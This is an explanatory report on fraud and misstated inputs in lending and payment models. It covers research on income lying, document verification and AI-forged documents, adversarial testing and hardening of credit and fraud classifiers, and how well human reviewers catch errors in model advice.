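The strongest sign of lying is in the stated incomes. Higher incomes went with fewer missed payments among borrowers with full documentation, but with more among low-documentation borrowers. The researchers used verified incomes to estimate what each low-documentation borrower probably earned, given their age, credit score, neighbourhood and other details. Stated income was on average 28.7% above the estimate. In loans from independent brokers, each standard-deviation increase in this excess went with a 4.0-point rise in delinquency, partly because a higher stated income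 had secured a larger loan. When the researchers ran the same test on verified incomes, an unexpectedly high income went with slightly fewer missed payments.

Jiang and colleagues describe the 4.0 points as about half of the 7.7-point gap, which probably overstates the share due to false income. Their published coefficients imply that one standard deviation was roughly $6,000 a month, but the average excess was $1,830, which by simple proportion would account for only about 15% of the gap. However, their model explained just 6.9% of the variation in income, so much of the measured "excess" must have been real income, which would mask some of the harm done by lies. The true share could be well above or below half.

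House prices complicate the comparison further, because borrowers default more often where prices fall. Bocian and Ernst criticised an earlier draft for leaving out price changes in each metropolitan area. The published version accounts for price changes by state, which may miss local slumps.

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found similar signs in mortgage borrowers' statements of assets. Far more borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it, a pattern that honest figures would not produce. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, and the difference exceeded 40 points where the lender had not verified the assets.

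Demanding proof of income may turn away both people who lie about their income and people with something else to hide, so the split between false income and selection matters less to a lender deciding whether to demand it. The bank in the first study charged little for the extra risk of low-documentation loans, adding only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points to the interest rate, or $160 to $600 a year on a $200,000 loan.

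### What each method proves

A check can be sound and still leave the important question open.

| Method | What a positive result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken directly from the applicant's bank | The money entered this account | Whether it was wages; debts and accounts elsewhere |
| Tax record | She declared this income to the tax office | Her income since then; anything undeclared |
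| Payroll record | The employer recorded this pay | Whether the employer is honest |
| Document forensics | The tool found no trace of editing | Whether the contents are true |
| Digital signature | The key's owner signed this exact file | Whether the contents were true at the time |
| Confirmation by a third party | Somebody replied "yes" | Who replied, and whether they knew |

A direct connection to the bank is a much stronger check than an uploaded statement, because the applicant can't edit what the bank sends. She can still arrange the payments, though. If a friend transfers €700 to her each month with the word "salary" in the description and she returns it in cash, the bank's data accurately records transfers that aren't income. Comparing the payer's account with one the employer is known to use would expose this. Tax records also help, because a person who inflated her declared income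 would usually have had to pay tax on the extra amount.

A digital signature lets a lender detect changes made to a document, such as a payslip, after it was signed. The issuer's software calculates a short code from the whole file, and changing a single digit of the salary produces a different code. The issuer then signs the code with a secret key, and the lender uses the issuer's public key to confirm that the signature matches the file. The lender must get that public key from the issuer or a trusted register, because a forger can sign a fake payslip with his own key and attach the matching public key. The signature will also be valid if a dishonest employer signs a false payslip.

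Chips in identity cards rely on the same kind of cryptography. In their survey of identity-document fraud, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) note that a chip resists visual forgery but needs a special reader, which rules it out for many online applications. Criminals can also relay the signal from a genuine chip elsewhere.

### Detecting AI-generated and AI-edited documents

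Where no signature or direct connection exists, lenders often fall back on inspecting the document. AI tools have made this harder.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on receipts, invoices and other documents. Half the images in each test were real, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70.2%. The test closest to a downloaded payslip used electronic documents in which one of two AI tools had changed an amount, a date or another key term. On these, the same detector scored 39.1% for one tool and 36.1% for the other. A detector that the researchers trained on documents averaged 85.3%, but it did no better than guessing on edits by one of those two tools. Some of the researchers work at the technology company Baidu.

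Das and colleagues, who all work at universities, ran a smaller test on identity cards. They printed 140 AI-made cards on plastic, photographed them with four devices and mixed the pictures with 136 images of genuine documents. None of the nine models they tried was reliable enough to use alone. Even GPT-5, which had the lowest error rate, missed 13.8% of the fakes when they set its cut-off to wrongly reject the same percentage of genuine cards. A lender would want to miss fewer fakes, but with the cut-off strict enough to miss only 5%, GPT-5 rejected 32% of the genuine cards. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 applicants sent in a fake, the lender would catch 95 and reject about 3,200 honest people.

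The danger may be smaller where an expert can examine a document closely. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that public image generators copied the appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details, and concluded that people may be overestimating the risk. That conclusion may not apply to ordinary payslips, which have few or none of the security features found in identity documents.

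People also struggle to spot altered documents that look genuine. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI agents to replace the name, address and account numbers in genuine financial documents, leaving the amounts unchanged. They gave the files to three experienced loan reviewers without mentioning the changes. Only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%) cited evidence of a real edit, and all 14 relied on numbers that did not match, such as two versions of an account number. No reviewer found evidence of an edit in the 31 files without a mismatch. The study had only three reviewers and no unaltered files for comparison, and it comes from Scam.ai, which sells detection tools.

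Reviewers cited a real edit in 9 of the 23 files with internal contradictions, but in only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file in the same application. Software can check every applicant's files for such contradictions at almost no cost. But a careful forger will remove them, so a lender should treat a warning as a reason to contact the issuer, and not take the absence of one as proof of income.

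### The Brahmbhatt case: confirmation through the borrower's channel

Contacting a third party is useful only if the lender really reaches it. In 2025, lenders accused companies owned by the telecoms businessman Bankim Brahmbhatt of borrowing against invented receivables (sums owed by customers). AltsWire reports that Alter Domus filed the complaint that summer on the lenders' behalf. According to The American Bazaar, the lenders say they are owed more than $500 million, and Brahmbhatt's lawyer says he disputes the fraud allegations.

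The most prominent lenders were experienced. HPS, BlackRock's private credit arm, took the riskiest part of the financing and BNP Paribas lent alongside it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock's HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025). They also had a procedure for checking the collateral. *The $430 Million Email*, an article in a trade magazine for firms that finance invoices, says the receivables were supposedly owed by large phone companies, including T-Mobile and Telstra, and that emails from these customers were used to verify them.

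An HPS analyst then noticed that one customer's email address used the wrong domain. Investigators allegedly found that every customer email used for verification over two years was fake. According to the article, Brahmbhatt's team had registered imitation domains and built websites for them. The Wire also reports that the lenders' court filing describes domains designed to mimic those of real telecom companies.

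If the allegations are true, the borrower was answering the lenders' questions about itself. The reply would have been "yes" whether or not the customer owed anything, so the check could not have detected a false invoice. In the formula for the value of a check, the chance of detection falls from 80% to zero, which eliminates the $96. Sending more emails would not have helped, because they would all have gone to the same people.

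A lender can verify a debt by finding contact details for the borrower's customer itself, for example in the customer's published accounts, and asking the customer's finance department to confirm the debt. It can also require customers to pay into an account that the lender holds, then match each payment to an invoice. Payments are more expensive to fake than emails because the borrower has to supply the money.

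The claims remain unproven. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into at least two of the companies in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock's HPS* (2025).

### Checking demand instead of orders

Since an inflated order is usually genuine, a manufacturer needs evidence of how much the customer can sell, or rules that make exaggeration unprofitable.

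The best evidence is sell-through data, meaning what shops sell to final buyers, as opposed to what the manufacturer ships to shops. Shops report these figures and may exaggerate them too, but the manufacturer can compare them with its own deliveries:

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries − sales

A shop that had 20 units, received 200 and reports sales of 190 should have 30 left. If a stock count finds 80, the shop sold only 140. This check fails if the shop also buys from a wholesaler or hides stock, so for some products the manufacturer can use warranty registrations or device activations as a second source.

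During a shortage, the manufacturer can divide the goods according to past sales. In the earlier example of two shops competing for 120 units, each gets 60 if both sold the same amount last year, and neither gains by ordering 200. This rule is unfair to a shop that has grown since then. It also gives shops that expect a shortage a reason to cut prices beforehand to build up a sales record. Using sales from before anyone could foresee the shortage reduces that incentive but makes the rule more unfair to shops that have grown.

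Deposits and cancellation charges make an exaggerated order expensive. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a shortage, in which case an extra unit on order earns a shop €10. If there is no shortage, the shop cancels the unit and pays a charge k. Exaggeration stops paying when

0.7 × k > 0.3 × 10

so the charge must exceed €4.29 per unit. If the chance of a shortage rises to 60%, the charge must exceed €15. A manufacturer that sets the charge in calm times will find it too low just when orders become least reliable.

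A high charge also discourages honest customers who are unsure of their demand, so the manufacturer may receive too few orders. It can reduce this effect by letting customers cancel a small share of each order for free. To detect duplicate orders like those Cisco's resellers placed, it can ask distributors to name the final customer and check whether any name appears more than once.

### When a check fails or no record exists

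A mismatch is not proof of fraud. An applicant who stated an income of €2,500 may have a payroll record of €2,380 because she took unpaid leave. A lender can ignore differences too small to affect its decision and rescore the application with the verified figure when the difference is larger. It can also ask the applicant to explain the difference before refusing credit.

Rescoring alone is too lenient towards deliberate lies, because a liar who is caught ends up no worse off than if she had told the truth. The audit model shows that a further penalty is needed, such as a waiting period before she can reapply. The lender should reserve this penalty for clear evidence of falsification, since an honest applicant can be the victim of a clerical error. If the source is temporarily unavailable, the lender should hold the application, because approving it by default would reward anyone who applied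 during the outage.

Sometimes no independent source exists. Jiang and colleagues note that self-employed borrowers often cannot prove their income in the standard way, partly because they have no employer to issue a tax form and partly because some do not want to reveal their full earnings to the tax office. Low-documentation loans were also more common in minority neighbourhoods. A lender that insists on standard records may therefore exclude many people who would have repaid.

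A lender may lose money by rejecting applicants because they lack standard records. In an invented example, 500 such applicants would otherwise qualify. Thirty have made a material misstatement and would cost the lender $4,000 each, while the other 470 would earn it $500 each. A manual review of invoices and a year of bank data costs $100 per applicant and detects 60% of the misstatements.

| Policy | Earned on sound loans | Lost on misstated loans | Cost of review | Result |
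|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 500 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve all unchecked | $235,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $115,000 |
| Review each by hand | $235,000 | $48,000 | $50,000 | $137,000 |

The slower check is the best choice here, although it has a lower detection rate and costs more than three times as much as the standard check. If a review is impossible, the lender can start with a small loan and increase it after several months of repayments, which limits the loss if the applicant lied and avoids refusing everyone.

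### The privacy objection

The checks that are hardest to fool can also reveal the most private information. A lender that connects to an applicant's bank account to confirm her salary may also see her payments to a clinic, trade union or church, and the names of people who send her money and never agreed to the inspection. She can refuse, but her consent is not entirely free if refusing means losing the loan. The lender also ends up holding sensitive data that thieves would want.

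Some of this exposure is unnecessary. The lender in the first example needed to know only whether the applicant's income was as high as she said. A bank or tax office could send a signed yes or no, so that the lender can verify the source without seeing her transactions. Where no such service exists, the lender can request one-time instead of continuous access to the account, extract the salary payments and delete the rest. This leaves less evidence for a later fraud investigation, so the lender should decide in advance which records it would need and how long to keep them.

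## Test the model with feasible manipulated records and harden it

Some frauds get past a detector even though every field is true, and some false fields can't be checked against any outside source. To learn what an attacker could gain in either case, a firm has to attack its own model with records that someone could actually submit.

### Write down the rules, freeze the fields and search

The test starts with the rules that genuine records obey, like those for the Luxembourg bank's overdraft requests. Simonetto and colleagues, like many other researchers, use past loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. In that data a loan runs for 36 or 60 months, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. The monthly instalment also has to match the terms of the loan:

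instalment = loan × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month costs $332 a month over 36 months and $222 over 60. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 and leaves the other fields alone, it describes a loan that cannot exist.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracted them automatically from past records. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the best set had 5,000 rules. It caught 75.1% of the records the researchers had deliberately made impossible, but 11.7% of genuine customers also broke at least one rule. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every impossible record but also rejected 85.6% of the genuine ones. Such rules are useful suggestions for an expert to confirm, but a lender should not use them to turn applicants away.

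Even a record that obeys the extracted rules may be impossible to produce. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages, altered their records to fool a detector, and then tried to rebuild each page to match. They succeeded for about 55% of the pages at best. Following the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few fields as possible, because the rules had missed subtle links between fields.

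Next, the tester freezes every field that the attacker cannot change, using the inventory of inputs, and searches the rest. CAPGD, a method from Simonetto and colleagues, calculates which small changes to the free fields would most mislead the model, takes a step in that direction and repairs any field that an equation determines. It also subtracts a penalty for broken rules. For the two Lending Club rules on terms and accounts, the penalty is

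min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

so a 47-month loan to somebody with 12 open accounts out of 10 gets a penalty of 11 + 2 = 13. When progress stalls, CAPGD halves its step. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first search gets stuck among invalid records.

One neural network recognised 68.3% of the Lending Club loans it should have refused. An older rule-aware attack left that figure unchanged, but CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. On network-traffic data with 360 rules, CAPGD fooled none of five models. A genetic search, like the one used on the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model, cut one model's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and, with ten times as many rounds, cut two more to zero. A firm that ran only CAPGD would have reported all five models as robust. Simonetto and colleagues recommend running CAPGD first because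 it is faster, then the genetic search on whatever survives.

The tester should then report two results: how much the model's performance fell, and how many feasible records changed its decision.

### FraudBench: one attack under three protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, published in August, showed how much the answer depends on when the tester applies the rules. They used four public datasets:

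| Dataset | Records | Share fraudulent or in default |
|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20% |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% |

They trained three kinds of model on a tenth of each dataset: a neural network, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient boosting) and an ensemble that averaged the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. The main attack used CAPGD with full access to the neural network and could change each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

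The first protocol attacks the model without applying the rules. The second runs the same attack and then discards invalid records. The third applies the rules during the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment after every step. Zeng and colleagues ran the third protocol twice, first with all fields free to change and then with the fields outside the attacker's control frozen. The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC and the number of valid records that changed its prediction, averaged over three training runs.

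| Protocol | Lending Club PR-AUC | Valid changes | IEEE-CIS PR-AUC | Valid changes | Sparkov PR-AUC | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Rules ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Rules built in | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
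| Rules built in, fields frozen | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

The European card data served as a control. Its fields are anonymous, so there are no rules for a record to break, and discarding invalid records made no difference.

On Lending Club, an attack that kept the instalments consistent and left the frozen fields unchanged found 2,832.3 valid records that changed the prediction, roughly one in ten of the loans in the test set. A tester who ran the attack without these constraints and discarded invalid records afterwards would find only 3.7 successful ones, mainly because the attack got the arithmetic wrong, and would mistakenly think the model nearly immune.

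Surprisingly, freezing fields helped the attacker. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions whether or not the fields were frozen. With all fields free, however, about a quarter of the records whose predictions changed were invalid, probably because the attack had also changed credit-bureau fields that the instalment repair does not correct.

On IEEE-CIS, the freeze cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. The Lending Club model depended on fields that a borrower can influence, such as loan amount, income, purpose and term, while the IEEE-CIS model relied mostly on fields that the payment company controls. FRAUD-RLA found similar protection for a random forest when card and shop histories were out of the attacker's reach, but not for a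 neural network.

Choosing which fields to freeze is a judgement. FraudBench treats each payment separately, so it misses a thief who keeps a calculated count low by spacing out his payments. The limit on changes is also the same for every field, although some are much harder to falsify than others. Under that limit, one category can fall only from 1 to 0.9 while another rises from 0 to 0.1. The repair reverses both changes, so the attack apparently never changed a loan's purpose. The counts include changed decisions in either direction, so some may be good borrowers who were refused, which no applicant would want.

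The results are also less informative about decision trees, which most banks use, because CAPGD needs gradients that trees do not have. Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost with Square Attack, which makes random changes and checks the model's output, but only under the first two protocols. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost did worst of the three models when the attack ignored the rules (0.037) and best when the tester discarded invalid records (0.548). Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a model, because Square Attack did not try to obey the rules under either protocol. A bank with a tree model can test it better using a genetic search with the rules built in.

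### Adversarial training

The best-studied way to harden a model is adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data:

1. Train the model on ordinary records.
2. Take some of the frauds or defaults from the training data and search for feasible changes that make the model accept them.
3. Label the altered records as frauds or defaults, and continue training on them together with ordinary records.
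4. Attack the updated model afresh, because the old changes may no longer fool it, and repeat until its performance under attack stops improving.
5. Test the final model on records it has never seen, both unaltered and newly attacked.

In mathematical terms, the firm looks for model weights θ that minimise

average of [ max over feasible x′ of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where x′ is an altered version of a record and y is its true class. The attack finds the worst feasible version of each record, and training reduces the error on it.

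Suppose a model refuses most applicants who state less than €2,500 a month. The attack raises some defaulters' stated incomes from €2,400 to €2,550, and these records are still labelled as defaults in training. The model learns to treat a stated income of €2,550 as weaker evidence that an applicant will repay, and to give more weight to missed payments. It may then refuse an honest applicant who earns €2,550 and once missed a payment, the same harm a higher cut-off causes.

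The labels are correct only if the change would not affect the real outcome. The attack should therefore change only fields where a false value is plausible or the change is irrelevant to the risk. Otherwise the model learns to ignore real improvements, such as a repaid debt.

In FraudBench, adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC under the rule-abiding attack on Lending Club from 0.105 to 0.316. Simonetto and colleagues applied the same method to five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data, with very different results. One network went from recognising 7.9% of bad loans under attack to 70.3%. But another, which had recognised 67.4% of unaltered bad loans before the training, recognised none of them afterwards.

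### Training against one attack and facing another

A firm can train a model only against attacks it has thought of. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), a University of Twente study published in September, tested how well such training protects against other attacks. The study used 396,030 Lending Club loans to test a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that learns how much attention to give each field based on the others).

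Their gradient attacks could change four fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, card debt and the share of the credit limit in use. Two of the attacks, PGD and the simpler fast gradient sign method (FGSM), pushed these fields towards approval by up to a tenth of each field's range. The other two were DeepFool, the smallest-change attack described earlier, and random noise, which set some values to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories.

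FGSM and PGD each cut the logistic regression's ROC AUC from 0.904 to 0.862, and the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. DeepFool reduced ROC AUC less, to 0.870, but reduced the share of defaulters caught more, to 56.2%. DeepFool stops as soon as a record crosses the cut-off, so it can reverse many decisions without moving records far down the ranking. A lender that reports only ROC AUC would therefore wrongly rank DeepFool as the mildest of the three attacks.

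The transformer's results show how far training carried over (ROC AUC):

| Trained against | Unaltered test data | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| A mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against FGSM did not improve resistance to noise, and the score under noise was slightly lower than without that training. The other two models showed the same pattern. Training on a mixture of attacks protected the transformer most evenly.

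At 0.980, the model apparently does better under attack than on honest data. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the model recognizing the attack itself, because FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount. The untrained models approved the same share of good borrowers with and without the gradient attacks, which suggests that only the defaulters' records were altered. If so, the model can identify defaulters by the shift alone.

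Suppose applicants state their incomes in whole hundreds and an attack adds exactly €317 to every defaulter's figure. A model can learn that an income ending in 17 means default, and it will then separate defaulters from other applicants better than it could before the attack. A real applicant who lies by adding €300 leaves no such mark. A competent attacker also wouldn't submit a change that made him look riskier, because he could send the original record. Training against DeepFool, whose changes vary from record to record, brought the score under DeepFool to 0.907, about the same as on unaltered data. This result is more credible evidence that training made the model more robust.

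After FGSM training, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered data rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. The study still concludes that the transformer and the neural network gained robustness without losing performance on unaltered data. Because the transformer's ROC AUC hardly changed, a lender that noticed the drop in defaulters caught could probably recover most of the loss by moving the cut-off.

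Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another American lender. Training carried over much as it had on Lending Club, and the neural network again scored higher under the attack it had trained against (0.811 for FGSM) than on unaltered data (0.698). All three models scored only about 0.70 on unaltered Prosper loans, which makes the 0.90 on Lending Club surprisingly high. The Lending Club extract may contain information that a real lender would not have.

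### Feedzai's test on real card payments

In card fraud, one change to a payment can alter dozens of calculated fields. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) present an attack developed at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The attack changes only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time or the card, and then updates the calculated fields to match. For example, if a card has spent €1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of €100, cutting that payment to €50 lowers the total to €1,150.

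Changing a payment's time is harder, because different payments then fall within the hour before it. Recalculating every total exactly would make training too slow, so the researchers estimated the new values. For a large shop's monthly count, they looked up the average at the new time. For a single card's history, they trained a separate model to predict how a delay would change it.

They also gave each change a cost in points, based on interviews with fraud experts. Hiding the network address takes 3 points, faking the location 4, changing the time up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49, for a maximum total of 100. An attacker limited to 30 points can disguise a payment but cannot replace the card. The figures are illustrative, but this method is closer to a fraudster's real choices than letting every field change by the same amount.

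The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The researchers trained a gradient-boosting model on ten weeks of payments and tested it on the last six. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a bank can rarely tolerate more. The attack accepted a change only if it lowered the fraud score, so a hardened model, unlike the Twente models, could never appear to do better under attack than on unmanipulated data.

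Hardening prevented a drop of about 30% in the model's score under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the unhardened model did no better than guessing. However, the hardened models scored 4% to 7% lower on unaltered payments. If losses moved in proportion to these scores, hardening would reduce total losses once moderate attacks made up roughly 12% to 19% of fraud. Altering 5% of the frauds used in training was enough to harden the model, and altering more reduced performance on unaltered payments.

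Feedzai has an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot check it because the data is private. The training and test attacks also used the same kinds of change, so the study does not show how the model would perform against other kinds. On the other hand, the simulated attacker could see the exact fraud score after every attempt, an advantage a real thief would not have.

### Other ways to harden a model

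FraudBench compared adversarial training with two simpler measures, clipping and an ensemble. Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. The ensemble averages three models described earlier. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, with rules built in and fields frozen for every dataset except the European card data.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
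|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cards | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping did not reliably help, and it clearly did harm on Sparkov. This is probably because the attack moved values by a tenth of a standard deviation, so few reached the limit, while clipping cut off genuine extreme values that help reveal fraud. If incomes average €3,000 with a standard deviation of €1,000, the limit is €6,000, so a false income of €2,480 passes unchanged.

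The ensemble did best on the European card dataset and very badly on two of the others. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the neural network. Models that learned from the same mutable fields can all misclassify a record because of the same false value, so averaging them adds little protection. The European card results also varied widely between training runs because that dataset contains so few frauds.

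None of these studies measured the effect of monotonic constraints, which force a model's score to move in only one direction as a field changes. Suppose a tree model estimates a 9% risk of default at an income of €2,000, 7% at €2,050 and 8.5% at €2,200. An applicant who earns €2,000 can exploit the accidental dip by claiming €50 more. Requiring that the estimated risk never rises with income removes the dip. It doesn't prevent an applicant from benefiting by claiming €3,000, because a higher income is supposed to lower the estimated risk.

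A monotonic model is also easy to test. If risk never rises with income and never falls with debt, the most favourable lie within any set limits combines the highest permitted income with the lowest permitted debt. The lender can rescore each refused application once with those values. If the model still refuses it, no lie about those two fields within the limits would work, so the lender doesn't need to search for one.

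Giving less weight to unverified fields reduces the overlap that made the Lending Club model vulnerable. In the earlier logistic regression, halving the weight on income more than doubled the amount by which a narrowly refused applicant had to overstate their income to be approved. However, the change makes the model less accurate if most people tell the truth. A lender can limit this loss of accuracy by entering verified and unverified income as separate fields, so that the model learns a weight for each. The American mortgage data suggests that the weights would differ a great deal, since high stated incomes went with more missed payments when nobody had checked them.

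Poisoning requires a different defence, such as limiting how much any one card or customer contributes to the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 gift-card purchases, suppose all 120 frauds are reported and the cut-off is 0.1. If a gang adds 500 harmless purchases from five cards, the score falls from 0.12 to 120/1,500 = 0.08, and the bank approves such payments automatically. If the bank counts at most ten purchases per card, only 50 of the added purchases count and the score is 120/1,050 = 0.114, so the payments still go to an analyst. The gang would need at least 21 cards to get below the cut-off.

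The bank can also run each retrained model on a fixed set of thoroughly investigated cases before releasing it. If the new version catches much less of one kind of fraud than the old one did, somebody should examine the records that caused the change. FraudBench, the Twente study and Feedzai's study all tested attacks on finished models, so they don't show how well either precaution works.

### Lies that match a true record

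A test with feasible records checks whether an altered application obeys the rules, but a well-constructed false application also obeys them. If a false record is identical to a genuine one, as with the forged and genuine bank statements, the model has to treat them alike, and adversarial training cannot change this.

If an honest record and a manipulated one are identical, the model gives them the same score, and training can only change that shared score. Suppose 1,000 applicants submit identical records, but some of them lied about their income. The honest applicants have a 6% risk of default and the liars 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. With 100 liars in the group, the average risk is 6.6%, and a well-trained model approves everybody. With 400 liars, the average is 8.4%, and the model refuses everybody, including 600 honest applicants whose own risk is below the limit. To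 separate the two groups, the lender needs information that is not in the record, such as a tax return sent by the tax office or a reviewer's discovery that the employer does not exist.

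## Design a human review that catches manipulated cases

A reviewer who sees only the false payslip given to the model can't expose a good forgery. She needs independent evidence, which she can get, for example, by phoning the employer on a number she looked up herself.

A reviewer can also help without new evidence if she judges cases differently from the model. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and a reviewer working alone gets 20 wrong. If her 20 mistakes include all of the model's 10, she cannot correct any of them. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she judges about 8 of those 10 correctly. But she also misjudges about 18 of the 90 cases that the model got right, so she improves the results only if she can tell which recommendations to override. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) suggests that overlapping mistakes may be one reason why people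 working with a model have often done worse than the model alone.

### Following wrong advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how well people use a model's advice on loans. They recruited 732 online workers, who each read profiles of 40 real Lending Club loans and estimated the chance of default. The profiles contained the same seven facts that the model used, so the workers had no extra evidence. Each estimate earned a score of

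1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if she defaults.

| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 0.757 |
| Worker who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| Worker who judged first, then saw the model's estimate and could revise | 0.813 |
| Worker who saw the model's estimate and learned the outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
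| Model alone | 0.823 |

The model's advice helped the workers, but they would have done better by copying it. Because 26% of the loans defaulted, even answering 30% for every loan would have scored about 0.806, slightly higher than the workers who were just shown the model's estimate.

Only the group that also received explanations of the loan estimates relied more on the model when its estimates were better. Confident workers were not more accurate, so a lender should not treat a reviewer's certainty as evidence of accuracy. However, the study tested lay people on genuine records, so it does not measure how well a loan officer would spot a false one.

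Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and ordinary online participants made teaching decisions with an AI's help. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 75.5%. People who received no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

Controlled experiments with fraud analysts are hard to find. The closest study is probably *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), which is about analysts who look for crimes committed by the same offender. These analysts often checked the AI's suggestions against a traditional table of offenders' behaviour. This gave them a separate way to judge the suggestions, though not necessarily new evidence.

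### Overriding good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a model's advice when following it would give better results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found this among 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

In the banking half of the experiment, members of the public each received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. Bankers then chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs, knowing that their own pay depended on what a chosen borrower had returned. Some bankers worked alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a generic model that used both. The personnel staff did a similar task with job applicants.

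Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but they earned no more than those without advice. The models were trained on the same pool of applicants, so their advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, although the researchers had warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The generic model still shifted their choices towards men and Germans. They ignored much of the useful advice and followed some of the harmful advice. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A lender that relies on reviewers to correct its model faces the same difficulty,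 although the experiment did not include false inputs.

Evidence from real loans is more mixed. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender to small businesses. The lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the profit would have been if the officers had followed the model.

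On average, the officers' changes cost about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they increased profit in 52% of cases. Officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts such as the state of the borrower's supply chain or whether relatives would help with repayment. They contributed less when they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at busy times or just before dinner. Other differences between the loans may explain part of these correlations.

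The study covers only approved loans, 61% of which the model had recommended refusing. It excludes loans that the model recommended approving but an officer refused, which are the cases where a review would stop a manipulated application. The average loss of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence of how well the officers protected the lender against false inputs.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluators that suggests when overriding an algorithm helps. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of corrections, typically where the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main improvement was fewer wrongful refusals, with no significant increase in risky approvals. A lender can't count on contradictory reasons to expose a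 well-made false application, because the application's details fit together and so will the model's reasons.

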